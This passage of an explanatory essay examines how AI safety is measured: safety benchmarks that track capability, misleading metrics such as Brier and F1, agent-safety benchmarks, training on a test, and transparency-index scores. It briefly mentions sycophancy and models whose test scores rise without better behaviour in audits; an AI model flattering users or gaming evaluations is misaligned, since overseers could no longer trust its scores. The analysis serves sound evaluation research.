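| Knowledge of ordinary moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Bias, when the text contains the answer | BBQ (disambiguated) | 0.77 |
| Bias in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
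| Bias, when the text doesn't contain the answer | BBQ (ambiguous) | −0.37 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the capability benchmarks, so a typical capability benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.84 (√0.71) with the score. TruthfulQA, the benchmark whose mentions the AI Index once counted, therefore tracked general capability almost as closely as an ordinary capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

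The choice of metric can produce this effect by itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no prediction, it has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One that assigns 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a much better score, since lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 when Ren and colleagues used a metric based only on the first part.

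### Is a high correlation a problem?

If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off whether or not safety researchers deserve the credit. A high correlation with capability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss TruthfulQA as a measure of outcomes. But it does make a rising TruthfulQA score weak evidence that the growing number of responsible AI papers has worked.

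*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study, argues that problems which shrink as models improve need less attention from safety specialists. The researchers also acknowledge limits. Correlations can change, and the one for TruthfulQA seemed lower among weaker models. The study focuses on benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and leaves out tests meant to detect when a model has become dangerous.

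A reader of that summary objected that a correlation doesn't show how much a score changes. Suppose a safety score rises steadily with capability, from 90.0% for the weakest model to 90.5% for the strongest. The correlation is 1, but no company could advertise the half-point gain as a breakthrough. Looking at the spread of scores as well would distinguish this case from one where capability makes a large difference.

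The sample is also small. Even with 26 independent models, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.39 about 5% of the time. Many of the models come from the same families, which leaves fewer independent observations. The correlations above 0.75 are convincing, but those near −0.3 could easily be noise.

### Later tests of the tests

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* and, with seven models, found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior as harmless and refusing to do harm (ρ = −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero (ρ = 0.02).

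The benchmarks also ranked these 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst of the 18 at recognizing harmless behavior on R-Judge, a test in which models judge records of what other agents did. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so a weak model may look safe partly because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks.

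R-Judge has a stranger flaw. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models, even though the program doesn't distinguish safe behavior from unsafe behavior.

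Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on the metric. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model identified correctly. A benchmark can therefore look like a capability test or a separate safety test, depending on which score a developer reports.

*PropensityBench* (2025) examined how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they act as agents. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. However, it measured ability with a leaderboard of users' preferences, which Ren and colleagues had classified as an alignment benchmark. This difference shows how blurred the line between safety and capability can be.

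In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks of the same property rank the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, while those for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly or not at all. Bias in stereotypes and bias in decisions may be different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

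How a benchmark collects and scores answers also mattered. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whatever they were supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues found that format was a stronger predictor than subject of whether two benchmarks would agree.

Their finding about BBQ is the most relevant to the AI Index. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or just bad at reasoning. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A lender that chose a model for its high BBQ accuracy might mainly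 be choosing one that reasons well.

### Training on the test

Goodhart's law applies to AI developers as well as universities, since a developer can raise a safety score by preparing a model for that particular test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. One test put the models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training them on similar cases improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

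Other kinds of training generalized better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the fictional test to about zero, although giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

Two models could therefore get the same score even if only one behaves well outside the test. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how closely the training resembled the test. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers they examined adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

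### Whether companies became less transparent

That finding comes from the third edition of an index that scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave the first ten companies an average of 37 points. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40.69 in 2025, which Stanford HAI rounds down to 40. Stanford HAI treats the fall as evidence that AI companies became less transparent, but other changes could also have affected the average.

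| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of information | Researchers' search | Companies' own reports | 7 companies' reports, researchers' search for 6 |

The rise in 2024 came with a new way of collecting information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked companies to report on every indicator. Companies became more transparent largely because of this request, and each disclosed information that had not been public before about an average of 16.6 indicators.

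In 2025, the researchers replaced most of the questions and made some of the others stricter. The old index gave a point for almost any description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". The new one requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained the model to have, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could lose the point.

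The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 in 2025 had not been in the 2024 edition: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, while the nine returning companies averaged 49.2. Without the newcomers, the overall average would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 17, so they account for about half of the fall.

How the researchers got their information probably affected the scores too. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that the researchers had to investigate averaged 25. Some of this gap must be because secretive companies are less willing to write reports. But a company also knows where its own disclosures are, and it can add new ones while filling in the form. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. Anthropic also stopped submitting one, but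 its score fell by only 5 points.

Transparency may still have declined. Wan and colleagues report some genuine reversals. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that submitted reports when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 14 of 19 in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. This drop is better evidence of a decline than the average score because it doesn't depend on the wording of the indicators, although the tougher questions may have discouraged some companies.

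A fairer comparison would use the nine indicators that stayed the same and the nine companies in both editions. Those 81 pairs of scores would show whether companies had stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before, but nine indicators cover only a small part of the transparency the index measures.

### The figures beside the paper count

Here are these series next to the AI Index's count of responsible AI papers. A dash means that there is no comparable figure here.

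| Year | Responsible AI papers | AIID incidents | Organizations reporting an incident | Average transparency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | Under 100 | – | – |
| 2020 | 489 | Under 100 | – | – |
| 2021 | 644 | Under 100 | – | – |
| 2022 | 696 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 992 | – | – | 37 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 233 | 8% | 58 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 362 | 8% | 41 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers rose by 19%, recorded incidents rose by 55%, the survey figure stayed the same and the average transparency score fell. Safety tests have no column because the models and tests change too much from year to year. On this evidence, the paper count doesn't predict the other measures, so it is a poor substitute for them.

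The table can't show that the research failed. There might have been 500 incidents in 2025 without the research. Research also takes time to reach products, so papers from 2025 could hardly have prevented many incidents that year. Incidents may also raise paper counts, since a widely reported incident can prompt researchers to study the problem.

A close match between paper counts and another measure would not show that the research worked. The number of responsible AI papers rose every year from 2019 to 2025, as did the total number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the correlation between the two series is 0.99. Any trend that matches the number of responsible AI papers will therefore match the total almost as well, and the total includes papers that make models more powerful. The transparency scores can be compared for only three years, and three numbers in random order have a one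 in six chance of rising each time.

To find out whether a method reduces harm, researchers would have to compare systems that use it with similar ones that don't. For the lender, that could mean checking its wrongful refusals before and after it changed its model, and comparing them with those of a bank that kept its old one.
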